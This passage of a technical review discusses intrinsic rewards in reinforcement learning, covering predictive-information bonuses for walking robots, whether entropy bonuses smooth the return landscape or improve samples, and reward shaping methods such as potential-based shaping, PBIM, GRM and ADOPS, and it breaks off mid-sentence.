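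The main comparison has a further weakness, since lowering ξ from 1 to 0.75 both adds predictive information to the reward and lowers the power of speed. After squaring, the reward at ξ = 0.75 contains speed to the power 1.5, while the reward at ξ = 1 is the signed square of speed. Part of the gain could come from the lower power, which gives slow robots relatively more reward. A run rewarded with speed to the power 1.5 alone would have separated the two effects.

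The supplementary experiments partly address this objection. In two of them, Montúfar and colleagues left out the squaring, so the runs at ξ = 1 maximised ordinary forward speed. In another, they replaced the product with a weighted sum, which is linear in speed at every weight. They report that a moderate amount of predictive information improved learning in all three, so the squaring cannot be the whole explanation.

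The weighted sum is the most informative of the supplementary tests because it also shows that the robot did not need a product. The contrast with 2013 must therefore come from something else. The later study used a different algorithm, gave the bonus far more weight than the 1 per cent that worked best in the arena, and used a controller with no built-in rhythm. The last difference seems the most likely to matter, because predictive information rewards each joint for moving back and forth regularly, which the 2013 walker could do from the start and Svenja had to learn. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

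Predictability may also have contributed little to the gain. In one supplementary experiment, the robot was rewarded for the predictive information in the joint state of each whole leg, with two bits for each of the leg's four directions of movement. This gave at least 256 states per leg, but the estimate still used only 100 readings. If a leg's readings were pure noise, with all states equally likely, the estimate would be roughly 5.9 bits or more, although the true value is zero and the largest possible estimate is 6.6. The bonus was therefore close to a plain reward for variety, and Montúfar and colleagues report that it helped about as much as the others. They did not test sensor entropy by itself, which had matched or beaten predictive information in 2013.

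### Evolving robots and artificial brains

The hope that a general-purpose measure could smooth a landscape came from work on evolution. *Evolving Spatiotemporal Coordination in a Modular Robotic System* (Prokopenko, Gerasimov and Tanev, 2006) quotes an earlier proposal by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv that some universal utility function might speed up evolution by "making the fitness landscape smoother". Klyubin and his co-authors had empowerment in mind, but Prokopenko and colleagues tried a measure related to predictive information.

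Their robot was a simulated snake made of identical segments, with no sensors. They evolved formulas for its joint angles in a population of 200 and selected the snakes by excess entropy. This measures how much information past joint angles give about future ones, over many time steps and several joints. Unlike the average used for Svenja, it accounts for relations between joints.

Prokopenko and colleagues selected only for this measure, not for speed, although the 2013 and 2016 papers both describe it as part of the fitness function. The experiment therefore tests whether an intrinsic measure can replace a task reward, and provides no direct evidence about mixing the two.

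The snakes evolved regular, travelling movements. One could cross obstacles three times as high as its segments were thick, and kept moving at half its normal speed when every third segment was disabled. But some well-coordinated snakes were slower than snakes evolved for speed in earlier work. Prokopenko and colleagues conclude that fast gaits are a subset of coordinated ones. This is mildly encouraging for mixtures, since a bonus for coordination would not rule out the fast gaits. However, the fastest gait may not be the most coordinated.

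Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015) did mix the two in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*. In their task, an agent at the bottom of a small grid sees falling blocks through a four-bit retina and has to catch the small ones and avoid the large ones. It needs memory to work out where a block will land. In earlier experiments, only about 10 per cent of populations had evolved a perfect solution, and the rest usually got stuck at around 80 per cent of the maximum.

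They tested eight intrinsic measures, one at a time, by multiplying each into the fitness:

fitness = 1.1^(number of correct decisions) × (1 + measure / its maximum)

The 1 in the bracket prevents an agent with no predictive information from scoring zero. The bracket can at most double an agent's fitness, about the same gain as seven more correct decisions out of 80. An agent that made 64 correct decisions and had the highest possible predictive information would still be less than half as fit as one that made all 80 correctly but had no predictive information. The bonus was therefore too small to make a typical trap score higher than the real solution.

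Five of the eight measures helped, including the length of the genome, which limits how large the agent's brain can grow, and the sparseness of the connections between its artificial neurons, but predictive information did not. Schossau and colleagues tried it in two forms, from sensors to later sensors and from sensors to later actions, with 128 repetitions of 10,000 generations each. They conclude that both forms hindered the search for the best agents, and they found the same in a second task, where the agent had to produce a sequence of bits that was hard to compress.

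Montúfar and colleagues describe this as a lack of substantial benefit, which is milder than what Schossau and colleagues concluded. They also stress that Schossau and colleagues used deterministic agents in a simple two-dimensional world, and evolved them instead of training them with gradients. Schossau and colleagues give a more specific explanation. Predictive information rewards agents for reacting to what they currently sense, but both of their tasks depend on memory. A walking robot can do well by responding to what it senses in its joints and feet, so the same bonus can suit walking and hinder tasks that need memory.

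The success of the other measures shows that multiplying in an intrinsic reward can help a search get past inferior peaks, depending on which reward is used. In the block task, predictive information must have failed because it made the good solutions harder to reach, since the bonus could add too little to shift the optimum.

### Later work

Later studies have used parts of the idea, but they do not show whether predictive information smooths a task reward. In *Predictive Information Accelerates Learning in RL*, Lee, Guo and colleagues (2020) trained agents to control simulated bodies from camera images, and added an objective that made the network's internal representation capture predictive information. The agents needed less experience to learn. But predictive information was never part of the reward, so it could not smooth the reward or shift its optimum.

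In *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023) do change the reward, by subtracting the entropy rate of the agent's trajectory. This corresponds to the second term of predictive information without the first. They aim to make robots easier for people to anticipate, and they present the result as a trade-off between predictability and task performance. Without the first term, which rewards variety, the bonus gives an agent no reason to explore, and the agent can maximize it by standing still.

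Martius, who co-wrote the 2013 study, later worked on a reward for regular arrangements of objects. In *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play* (Sancaktar, Piater and Martius, 2023), a simulated robot first plays with blocks without any task, and earns reward both for regularity and for situations where its model of the world is uncertain. It builds towers by itself, and afterwards does much better at assembly tasks it has not practised. Here too variety and order appear together, but the intrinsic reward guides the play before the task and is not mixed with the task reward, so it cannot change the intended optimum.

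Mutual information is also used in rewards other than predictive information. *Mutual Information State Intrinsic Control* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2021) rewards an agent for the mutual information between its own state and the state of its surroundings. A simulated robot trained this way learned to pick up and place an object without any task reward. The reward measures the agent's control over objects at a given time, whereas predictive information measures how well the past predicts the future.

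Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, compare predictive information with empowerment and other measures in a standard model of a magnet. The comparison involves no external task, but their point that predictive information takes no account of energy also applies to the robots. A robot can get the bonus by moving all its joints vigorously, and neither the 2013 nor the 2016 reward included a penalty for the effort.

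## Is the gain due to a smoother landscape or to more informative samples?

A bonus can speed up learning even when the task's landscape has a single peak, because the learner follows an estimate of the gradient, and the bonus changes both that estimate and the runs used to compute it. This may be how predictive information helped the robots escape the arena sooner, and Svenja may have benefited in the same way. Ahmed and colleagues argue that an entropy bonus can affect learning in only two ways, by changing the landscape or by making the gradient estimates less noisy. Both often happen at once, and a learning curve does not show how much each contributed.

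### A corridor with one peak

Bolland and colleagues use a corridor of 15 tiles to isolate the effect on the estimates. The agent starts on tile 1 and chooses left or right at each step. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays where it is. It receives a reward of 100 for reaching tile 15 and no other reward. The discount factor is 0.99. The policy has one parameter, the probability θ of choosing right.

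The return has a single peak, at θ = 1, so there is no other peak for smoothing to remove. But the learner estimates the slope from a batch of only 8 runs of 100 steps, and if none of them succeeds, the estimate is zero and θ does not change. At θ = 0.5, a run reaches the end about 1.7 per cent of the time, so about 87 per cent of batches contain no success. At θ = 0.3, fewer than one batch in 800 contains a success.

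Adding action entropy or state-visitation entropy also gives an objective with one peak, which Bolland and colleagues place at θ = 1 in both cases. For action entropy this can only be approximate, because entropy falls infinitely steeply at θ = 1, but the peak shifts so little that they ignore it. Neither bonus removes a local optimum here, but both make an update more likely to raise θ.

They describe a policy with a small θ as locally optimal over the states and actions it usually visits. An agent with this policy spends nearly all its time on the first few tiles, where every policy earns zero, so its data don't show that changing the policy would help. But the exact return rises with θ everywhere, so increasing θ would help.

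### The efficiency and attraction criteria

Let d̂ be the estimated direction of an update. A small enough step along d̂ raises the learning objective L if d̂ · ∇L(θ) is positive. Bolland and colleagues call an exploration strategy δ-efficient if this happens with probability at least δ at almost every θ in the region of interest:

P( d̂ · ∇L(θ) > 0 ) ≥ δ

An estimate of the slope can be right on average and still be inefficient. In the corridor without a bonus, for example, a rare batch with a success gives a large positive slope, and almost all other batches give zero.

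High efficiency is not enough, because an update can raise L by raising the intrinsic return alone. The learner may then settle near θᵢₙₜ, the parameters with the highest intrinsic return, instead of θ†, the parameters that maximise L. A strategy is δ-attractive if some ball centred on θ† contains θᵢₙₜ and, at almost every θ in that ball, an update raises the extrinsic return with probability at least δ:

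P( d̂ · ∇J(θ) > 0 ) ≥ δ

In the corridor, action entropy is highest at θ = 0.5, so the ball has to cover the range from 0.5 to 1. Action entropy has a negative slope just above 0.5, so if the learner computes that slope exactly, every batch without a success lowers θ, and δ can be no more than about 0.13. State entropy is highest at a larger θ, because an agent that chooses left and right equally often rarely gets past the first few tiles. A state entropy bonus therefore keeps pushing the agent towards the target for longer.

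Both criteria measure how often an update goes the right way but not how far it goes, so noise can improve them. Suppose θ = 0.5 and there is no bonus. Adding a small random number, equally likely to be positive or negative, to the estimated slope raises the chance of an upward step from about 13 per cent to about 56 per cent, although it adds no information about the target. A value of δ is therefore good evidence of informative samples only if it is well above one half.

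### Mazes with and without a penalty for moving

Bolland and colleagues trained the neural networks in seven mazes from the standard MiniGrid collection, under two task rewards. Each update used 32 trajectories of 100 steps, and they repeated the training five times for each setting.

The dense reward penalises every action except idling, and agents trained on it alone often stood still in five mazes. Both bonuses got agents moving in those mazes, but lowered the return in the two where the task reward alone had worked well. The sparse reward was 1,000 at the target and zero everywhere else. With this reward, all three learning objectives gave high returns in five mazes, where the task reward alone produced the best policies. In the other two, a 16 × 16 empty room and an 11 × 11 maze with several walls, only state entropy led to a good policy.

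In three mazes, agents trained on the task reward alone often idled with its dense version but did well with its sparse one. The maze and the network were the same, so the dense version's penalty for moving must have caused the idling, and a bonus that overcomes this penalty changes the landscape. In the two hardest mazes, the task reward alone failed in both versions, so the penalty can't be the only obstacle there. The sparse version has no such penalty for a bonus to offset.

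For those two mazes, Bolland and colleagues measured how often five successive updates improved each objective by more than 0.2. The objective with state entropy improved much more often than the task return did in training without the bonus. This is weak evidence, since the combined objective can improve through entropy alone. Better evidence is that, during training with the bonus, updates rarely improved the task return at first but did so more often later. The agent had presumably begun to reach the target by then, so its runs contained information about the task.

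### Flat regions without sampling noise

More runs per update would solve the 15-tile corridor, but in some flat regions learning is very slow even with unlimited data. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) analyses an agent that earns most of its reward by finishing an episode close to a target. The analysis assumes small updates and so many episodes that the estimated gradient equals the true one.

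Let d be the initial distance to the target, measured in target widths, where the width includes the scatter from the agent's own noise. If the cost of effort is negligible, the learning time for large d grows roughly as

e^(d²/2) / d²

Starting five widths from the target instead of three multiplies the learning time by several hundred. Vastola and Rajan then let the agent adapt its noise so that the target stays about one standard deviation away. With this adaptation, learning time grows only as the cube of the distance, and the same change of starting point multiplies it by about four. Learning time still grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, but it hardly depends on the number of time steps before the reward.

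Variation in the task can have the same effect as deliberate noise. When the target's position depends on features that vary widely between episodes, the learner's weights at first move away from their correct values, which scatters its endpoints and makes hits more frequent.

The return in this model has one peak when effort carries no penalty, so the delay comes entirely from the lack of slope. "Smoothing" can therefore mean either removing peaks from the exact landscape or adding slope to its flat regions. A bonus that adds slope would help even a learner with perfect gradient estimates, as strong entropy bonuses did in Rubin and Ringel's toy tasks.

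### A penalty that stops exploration

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, varied the reward in tasks that need memory. They compared two older recurrent networks (GRU and LSTM), three newer ones (RetNet, GatedDeltaNet and Mamba-2) and a control without memory. They trained each network with PPO, ten times without a bonus and ten times with each of two bonuses for novelty within an episode. E3B rewards every step according to how unusual the observation is compared with earlier ones in the episode. NovelD gives a reward only on a first visit, and only if the new observation is sufficiently more novel than the last.

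In the main task, MysteryPath, an invisible path leads to a visible goal. An agent that steps off the path goes back to the start, but the path stays the same throughout the episode, so the agent can succeed by remembering which steps were safe. An episode lasts at most 128 steps. The sparse reward gives 1 for reaching the goal. The penalty version also subtracts 1/128 for each step off the path, and the aligned version gives 0.1 for each step of progress along it. The table shows average success rates.

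| Network | Sparse | Sparse + E3B | Penalty | Penalty + E3B | Aligned | Aligned + E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

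Malegaonkar and colleagues say that the penalty leaves the optimum unchanged because an agent can avoid every fall, which is strictly true only if the agent already knows the path. But ten falls subtract only 0.08 from the total reward, so finding the goal is still far better than staying put. Without a bonus, every network still ended with a success rate of 0.00. The agents stopped falling and moved randomly among tiles they knew were safe until time ran out. Both bonuses prevented this. With NovelD, RetNet reached a success rate of 0.57 and GatedDeltaNet reached 0.59.

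They call the freeze a sampling failure, because agents without a bonus never reached the goal in 20 million steps. That rules out a failure to learn from goals they had found, but not a local optimum. Suppose a frozen agent tries an unknown tile with a small probability ε. The expected penalty is proportional to ε, but reaching the goal takes several such steps, so the probability of reaching it is of order ε² or smaller. The exact gradient therefore points towards staying frozen, just as it points towards "always left" in the blind two-state task. In the sparse runs, which had neither a penalty nor a bonus, the same networks with memory reached the goal in 14 to 20 per cent of test episodes, which also suggests that the freeze is a local optimum.

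The reported times of the first successes also complicate the sampling explanation. In the penalty runs with a bonus, most first successes come before step 6,000, and some as early as step 409. Under the listed settings, PPO collects 8,192 steps before its first update, so the bonus could not have changed the policy by then. If the counts are right, an untrained agent can reach the goal without the bonus, and the penalty then trains it to stop trying to reach the goal.

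Malegaonkar and colleagues also argue that the bonus did not simply outweigh the penalty, because NovelD's average reward per step was only 0.3 times the penalty for a fall. But the agent receives the penalty only when it falls. GatedDeltaNet with NovelD fell about seven times per episode, for a total penalty of 0.05, whereas a bonus of that average size adds up to 0.3 over 128 steps. The bonus may well have made exploring worthwhile by itself.

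E3B did harm when added to the aligned reward, which already teaches the network what to remember. It lowered RetNet's success from 0.75 to 0.61 and also hurt three other networks with memory, while GatedDeltaNet hardly changed. NovelD interfered less and raised GatedDeltaNet from 0.67 to 0.82. Frequent reward alone did not make a bonus unnecessary. When Malegaonkar and colleagues instead added a tiny reward for re-entering familiar tiles, success without a bonus fell to between 0.02 and 0.07 for the networks with memory. Adding E3B raised success to 0.55 for RetNet and 0.62 for GatedDeltaNet.

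In a second task, the agent has to look at an object near the start of a corridor and pick the matching one at the end. With a narrow field of view, the GRU, LSTM and RetNet had a success rate of about 0.50 without E3B, no better than guessing, and 0.91 to 0.98 with it. A penalty for moving did not make the agent freeze here, although one action carried no penalty. This is probably because guessing already succeeds half the time, so walking to the far end is worth the small penalty from the start. In a third task, the agent had to repeat ten symbols in reverse order, and its actions hardly affect what it observes. Neither bonus changed the success rate by more than 0.08, in line with a proof in the same paper that such bonuses are redundant in such tasks.

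Malegaonkar and colleagues expected the bonus to improve what the networks remember. To test this, they trained a simple classifier to predict from a network's internal state whether a neighbouring tile was on the path. With E3B, GatedDeltaNet's success on the sparse task rose from 0.17 to 0.63, but the classifier's score, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose by only 0.016. They probed two training runs per setting. The result suggests that E3B changed where the agent went more than what it stored. Either better samples or an escape from a local optimum could explain this.

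### Using intrinsic rewards only to collect data

A cleaner test of the sampling explanation would gather experience with the intrinsic reward and evaluate it with the task reward alone. Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, come close to this. They make several copies of the current policy and train each for five updates on a different intrinsic reward. They then compute the gradient of the extrinsic (task) return at each copy and use the chain rule to turn these gradients into an update of the original policy.

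In sparse-reward tasks, the method did better than several exploration methods, including one that adds a novelty bonus to the task reward. Cho and Tran never mix the intrinsic and task rewards, so a smoother mixture can't explain the gain. But their method still changes the landscape, because it maximises the task return that a policy would have after five updates on the intrinsic reward. That objective can have a useful slope even where the task return itself is flat.

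A bonus does not always produce informative samples. In a sparse-reward test with 32 attempts per prompt, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that early in training most groups of attempts failed entirely and gave no signal. Language models face the same problem on hard questions, and more randomness may not solve it. *POPE* (2026) tried several standard ways of encouraging exploration, including a bonus, while training a 4-billion-parameter model on hard reasoning problems. Few of the problems became solvable, and the model's entropy grew out of control. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* cites evidence from simulated robots that careful initialisation of the policy can supply useful exploration, which leaves less for an entropy bonus to add.

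### Experiments that would separate the explanations

If a bonus only improves the samples, its advantage should disappear when the learner has the exact gradient. In the 5 × 5 grid of Ahmed and colleagues, some runs with exact gradients alone ended at the smaller reward, and adding a fading entropy bonus led them to the larger one, so the landscape explanation holds there. In the 15-tile corridor, exact gradient ascent would reach θ = 1 without a bonus. Plateaus slow exact ascent too, so the comparison has to run long enough and measure both where learning ends and how fast it gets there. Exact gradients are available only in small tasks with known dynamics.

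In larger tasks, researchers can examine the return around a stalled policy. Ahmed and colleagues move the parameters a distance α forwards and backwards along many random directions d, and record the two changes in return, Δ₊ and Δ₋. If the surface is roughly quadratic nearby,

Δ₊ − Δ₋ = 2α ∇J · d

Δ₊ + Δ₋ = α² dᵀHd

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The difference measures the slope along d and the sum measures the curvature. Two losses in every direction suggest a peak, and changes near zero suggest a plateau.

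The measurement is also limited by sampling. At θ = 0.3 in the corridor, even 1,000 runs would usually contain no success, so the slope would look like zero. In a network with many parameters, random directions can also miss the few that lead upward. A slice along the straight line between two policies may show two peaks separated by a valley even when a curved path around the valley connects them.

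Larger batches are easier to try. In the corridor at θ = 0.5, about 170 runs per update would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with 13 per cent for 8 runs. At θ = 0.3, the same chance would take at least 20,000 runs. No number of runs helps in the blind two-state task, where the true slope points the wrong way. Noisier actions also reduce the variance of the gradient estimate, so Ahmed and colleagues used large batches for their walking robots. The large batches make lower variance a less likely explanation for the hopper's gains.

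If larger batches did close the gap, sampling would be the cause, though not necessarily because of noise in each separate estimate. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) shows that curvature and gradient noise alone do not determine how learning proceeds. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that, for one family of policy gradient methods, the variance is unbounded with or without a baseline. The baseline helps by making updates less aggressive. An aggressive update can commit the policy to one action before it has tried the others properly, and the next batch then contains little evidence against that choice. A bonus that keeps the policy varied could help for the same reason.

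Removing the bonus partway through training can distinguish a local optimum from a plateau. If the bonus has moved a stalled policy a short distance from a local optimum, the policy will return there once the bonus is removed, as it would from θ = 0.2 to θ = 0 in the blind task. On a plateau, as in the corridor task, a policy moved from θ = 0.3 to θ = 0.5 would stay there until a batch containing a success moved it, usually upward.

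The same procedure could show why E3B did harm under the aligned reward. If RetNet's success rises from 0.61 towards 0.75 once E3B is removed, the bonus was keeping the policy away from a better one nearby. If it stays at 0.61 even with much larger batches, E3B probably led the network to a different local optimum of the task reward.

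## Which kinds of shaping are proved to keep the optimal policies?

Potential-based shaping is the only fixed form of added reward that keeps the optimal policies of every task. It changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so it also leaves every local optimum where it was. Researchers have extended the guarantee to novelty bonuses, mostly by subtracting the bonus later in the run. A 2025 method called ADOPS lets the bonus change some policies' returns more than others', but it needs estimates of the task's own values to keep the optimal policies.

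### The potential-based shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a designer can add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ without changing which policies are optimal. The potential Φ can be any bounded function of the state. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

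The positive term in each bracket cancels the negative term in the next. After T steps only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left, and the first part shrinks to zero as T grows. Every endless run therefore gets a total shaping reward of −Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same constant.

Suppose an agent starts in state A, where it can stay or move to B. From B it can go back to A or move on to C, where it remains forever. Reaching C gives a reward of 10, the discount factor is 0.9, and the potentials of A, B and C are 2, 5 and 0. The shaping reward is then 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 for moving from A to B, −3.2 for going back, −5 for moving from B to C, and −0.2 for each step the agent stays in A.

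| Behaviour | Task return | Shaping total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 9 | −2 | 7 |
| A, B, A, B, C | 7.29 | −2 | 5.29 |
| Stay in A | 0 | −2 | −2 |

If we keep the shaping reward of 2.5 for moving from A to B and drop the other three, the direct route earns 11.5. An agent that goes back and forth between A and B forever earns 2.5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 13.2, so the best policy never reaches C. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) recalls a real case of this failure, in which an agent rewarded for moving a simulated bicycle towards its goal learned to ride in small circles.

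The theorem also has a converse. If F is not potential-based, it changes the optimal policies for some task dynamics and rewards. Suppose two runs from the same state have shaping totals of 3 and 1. In a task where the agent chooses between them and the second earns 1 more in task reward, the second is better, but the first has the higher shaped reward. An F that preserves the optimal policies in every such task must therefore give the same total to all runs from a given state. Call that total −Φ(s). It equals the first shaping reward plus γ times the total from the next state, so −Φ(s) = F(s, s′) − γΦ(s′), which rearranges to the potential-based formula.

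### Bonuses that depend only on the state

In *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration*, Malomgré and Simoens (2025) claim a much broader guarantee, that any intrinsic reward that depends only on the state leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Their agents earn a bonus for being in states that resemble those an expert visited. They argue for the guarantee in an appendix, citing the 1999 theorem.

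They correctly split the value of a policy into a task part and an intrinsic part, but then conclude that the intrinsic part cannot affect how policies rank, because it is additive and does not depend directly on actions. This does not follow, because the policy determines which states the agent visits, and so how much of the bonus it collects.

A bonus that depends only on the state can change the optimal policy, as an example with two states shows. The agent starts in X, where it can stay or move to Y, and once in Y it remains there for ever. Each step in Y earns a task reward of 1, each step in X earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Moving at once gives a task return of 9 and always staying gives 0, so moving at once is optimal. With a bonus of 2 for every step in X, staying gives 20 and moving at once gives 2 + 9 = 11, so staying becomes optimal.

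The same appendix contains another counterexample. In a chain of six states, the first three and the last each give a bonus of 1, and the last also gives a task reward of 10 and ends the run. Malomgré and Simoens warn that an agent could get stuck among the early states, and they present this as a pitfall of learning. With the discount factor of 0.99 from their experiments, however, staying there is the optimal policy under the combined reward, because moving between the first two states forever yields a return of 100, while going straight to the end yields about 13.

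Their main text also requires the bonus to decay to zero, and any guarantee comes from that decay. A designer who wants to keep a state bonus b can instead use it as the potential, adding γb(s′) − b(s) to the task reward. In the two-state example, staying and moving then both have a shaping total of −2.

### Guaranteed preservation or smoothing

A constant shift cannot remove a local optimum. In the blind two-state task, the agent starts on the right with probability 0.4. If the right-hand side has a potential of 10 and the left-hand side a potential of 0, shaping lowers the whole return curve by 4, and the local optimum at θ = 0 remains.

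Bolland and colleagues describe this choice in terms of coherence and pseudoconcavity. If an exploration method guarantees coherence with ε = 0 in every task, its learning objective has the same shape as the task return, so it has a single peak only if the task return already does. If a method removes peaks, its coherence depends on the task or holds only for some ε above zero. They state that the theorem requires the learning objective to equal the return, though strictly the two can differ by a constant.

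A constant shift preserves the ranking of all policies, so the guarantee also holds for restricted policy classes and for agents that cannot observe the full state.

Potential-based shaping can also change how an agent learns from samples. In an endless run, the shaping rewards from any step t onwards total −Φ(sₜ). If a policy gradient algorithm weights each action by the sum of all later rewards, shaping is therefore equivalent to subtracting Φ(sₜ) as a baseline. This can make the gradient estimate less noisy, but it adds no information about which actions lead to success.

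This changes when runs are cut short. In the 15-tile corridor, the learner records only 100 steps, which leaves 0.99¹⁰⁰ Φ(s₁₀₀) ≈ 0.37 Φ(s₁₀₀) in the sum. If the potential rises towards the target, a failed run scores higher the closer it ends to the target, so a batch without successes can still give a useful update direction. The leftover term estimates what the agent would have earned after the cut, and its accuracy depends on the designer's choice of Φ.

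Shaping helps most when the learner looks only a short way ahead. Ng and colleagues suggested using each state's optimal value as its potential. In the three-state example, these values are 9, 10 and 0. The best actions in A and B then each get an immediate shaped reward of 0, while staying in A gets −0.9 and going back from B gets −1.9, so an agent that compares only immediate rewards will act optimally.

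Malegaonkar and colleagues work out a similar case in a simplified version of their object-matching task. One of four actions at the start reveals the object the agent must later match, but none earns an immediate reward. An agent that goes by immediate reward picks at random, so it looks at the object a quarter of the time, guesses otherwise, and succeeds in about 62 per cent of runs. With the optimal values as the potential Φ, it always looks first and always succeeds. A designer who knows the optimal values has already solved the task, so in practice Φ is a guess or an estimate. As Malegaonkar and colleagues note, Wiewiora showed in 2003 that shaping with a potential is equivalent to starting the learner with different initial value estimates.

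### Runs that end and potentials that change

If a run ends after N steps, the shaping total is γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), which depends on the final state. Suppose an agent can leave a room in one step by either of two exits. The first earns a task reward of 1 and has a potential of 0, while the second earns no task reward and has a potential of 5. With γ = 0.9, the second exit earns 4.5 more shaping reward than the first and becomes the better choice. Grzes solved this in 2017 by setting the potential to zero at the end of every run.

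Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential can also change over time, because the terms cancel for Φ(s, t) just as they do for Φ(s). A potential that depends on the action is harder to use, because the leftover −Φ(s, a) differs between actions and the algorithm has to add it back before choosing one. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert ordinary reward functions into potentials that depend on both action and time, but Behboudian and colleagues later proved that the conversion can change the optimal policy.

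The proofs also assume that the learner receives exactly the rewards in the formula. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines when the guarantees still hold in practical systems that store old experience, learn from their own value estimates or rescale rewards. Stored experience can break the guarantee if Φ has changed since the algorithm recorded a step, because the stored reward contains the old potential, which no longer cancels against newer rewards.

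### Paying a novelty bonus back

A novelty bonus depends on what the agent has already seen, so no function of the current state alone can express it. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple way to convert such a bonus into a potential-based form. The method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), pays the bonus as usual until the last step of the run, then subtracts all the bonuses the agent has received, scaled up to undo the discounting.

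In a four-step run with γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 1 at each of the first three steps, the discounted bonuses sum to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The penalty at the last step is 2.71 / 0.9³ ≈ 3.72, so the run's discounted intrinsic rewards sum to zero.

This is equivalent to potential-based shaping. Let Fₜ be the bonus at step t and Uₜ the discounted total of bonuses from step t to the end. Then Fₜ = Uₜ − γUₜ₊₁, so with Φₜ = −Uₜ every bonus already has the form γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ. The designer needs to correct only the final step and does not need to know Uₜ, because the bonus already equals this difference.

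The proof requires that the bonus at each step does not depend on later actions. At any point in a run, the remaining bonuses then sum to minus the value of those already received, which the agent can no longer change. Count bonuses and prediction errors meet this condition, but empowerment usually does not, because it measures what the agent's future actions could achieve.

In practice, the deduction at the end of a run can mislead the learner. Most novelty bonuses are positive, so the last step gets a large negative reward, and in many tasks that is the step where the agent reaches its goal. A normalised version of PBIM first subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, which brings the expected deduction close to zero.

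Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues extend the method to other schedules for subtracting bonuses and call the result generalized reward matching (GRM). A schedule is valid if it subtracts each bonus exactly once and never before the agent has received it. The version they test subtracts each bonus D steps after the agent receives it, or at the end of the run if that is sooner. With D = 0, the subtraction cancels the bonus immediately, and if D is as long as the run, GRM becomes PBIM. They prove that GRM covers the same set of rewards as the general form of potential-based shaping.

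Under either method, the intrinsic rewards in every complete run sum to zero, so each policy's exact return is its task return. Subtracting the bonus later therefore cannot remove a local optimum, and neither can ordinary potential-based shaping. Either method can help only until the agent connects the bonus with its later subtraction. Forbes and colleagues consider long delays an advantage because they make it harder for the agent to learn that the bonus is eventually cancelled out.

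They tested the methods in DoorKey, a small grid where an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a corner. The agent earns a reward of 1 at the corner and nothing elsewhere. The bonus is α/n on the nth visit to a position within a run, with visits counted separately with and without the key. The table gives the results for α = 0.025 and a discount factor of 0.995.

| Reward | Million steps to converge | Steps per run afterwards |
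|---|---|---|
| No bonus | did not converge | 634.8 |
| Plain bonus | 6.07 | 62.0 |
| PBIM | did not converge | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.26 | 51.2 |
| GRM, delay 10 | 1.18 | 37.6 |
| GRM, delay 10, normalised | 1.19 | 38.0 |
| GRM, delay 1 | 5.86 | 35.7 |
| GRM, delay 1, normalised | 1.67 | 37.5 |

The plain bonus changes the optimum here by making waiting worthwhile. Next to the goal, a one-step delay reduces the reward by 0.005, but revisiting the same position gives a bonus larger than that until the fifth visit. Agents with the plain bonus therefore took about 62 steps to finish, compared with 36 to 38 under GRM.

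The best policy under PBIM is the best policy for the task, but the PBIM results show that this doesn't ensure training will find it. Agents hardly ever reached the goal without normalisation, and still took 51 steps with it. The differences between the GRM versions may be partly luck, because the reported spread is across 16 parallel copies of the environment, not repeated training runs.

At α = 0.005 and a discount factor of 0.99, the agent gains nothing by waiting, and it learned the task even without a bonus. The plain bonus cut the time to converge from 2.95 to 1.46 million steps. Normalised PBIM needed 1.67 million, so it was no faster than the plain bonus when that bonus was already harmless.

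### ADOPS and the task's own values

Subtracting bonuses later works badly in long runs because the amount subtracted has to grow to offset the discounting. With a discount factor of 0.995, offsetting a bonus from the first step of a 640-step run means subtracting about 25 times that bonus at the end. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, runs can last 4,500 steps, and the usual discount factor for novelty bonuses is 0.99. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, calculated that the final amounts subtracted could reach about 10¹⁹ and observed amounts that large. Both versions of PBIM soon produced agents that stood still and never scored. GRM did better with shorter delays, and best with a delay of one step.

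Their alternative, ADOPS, does not require the bonus to cancel. The optimal policies stay the same if two conditions hold in every state:

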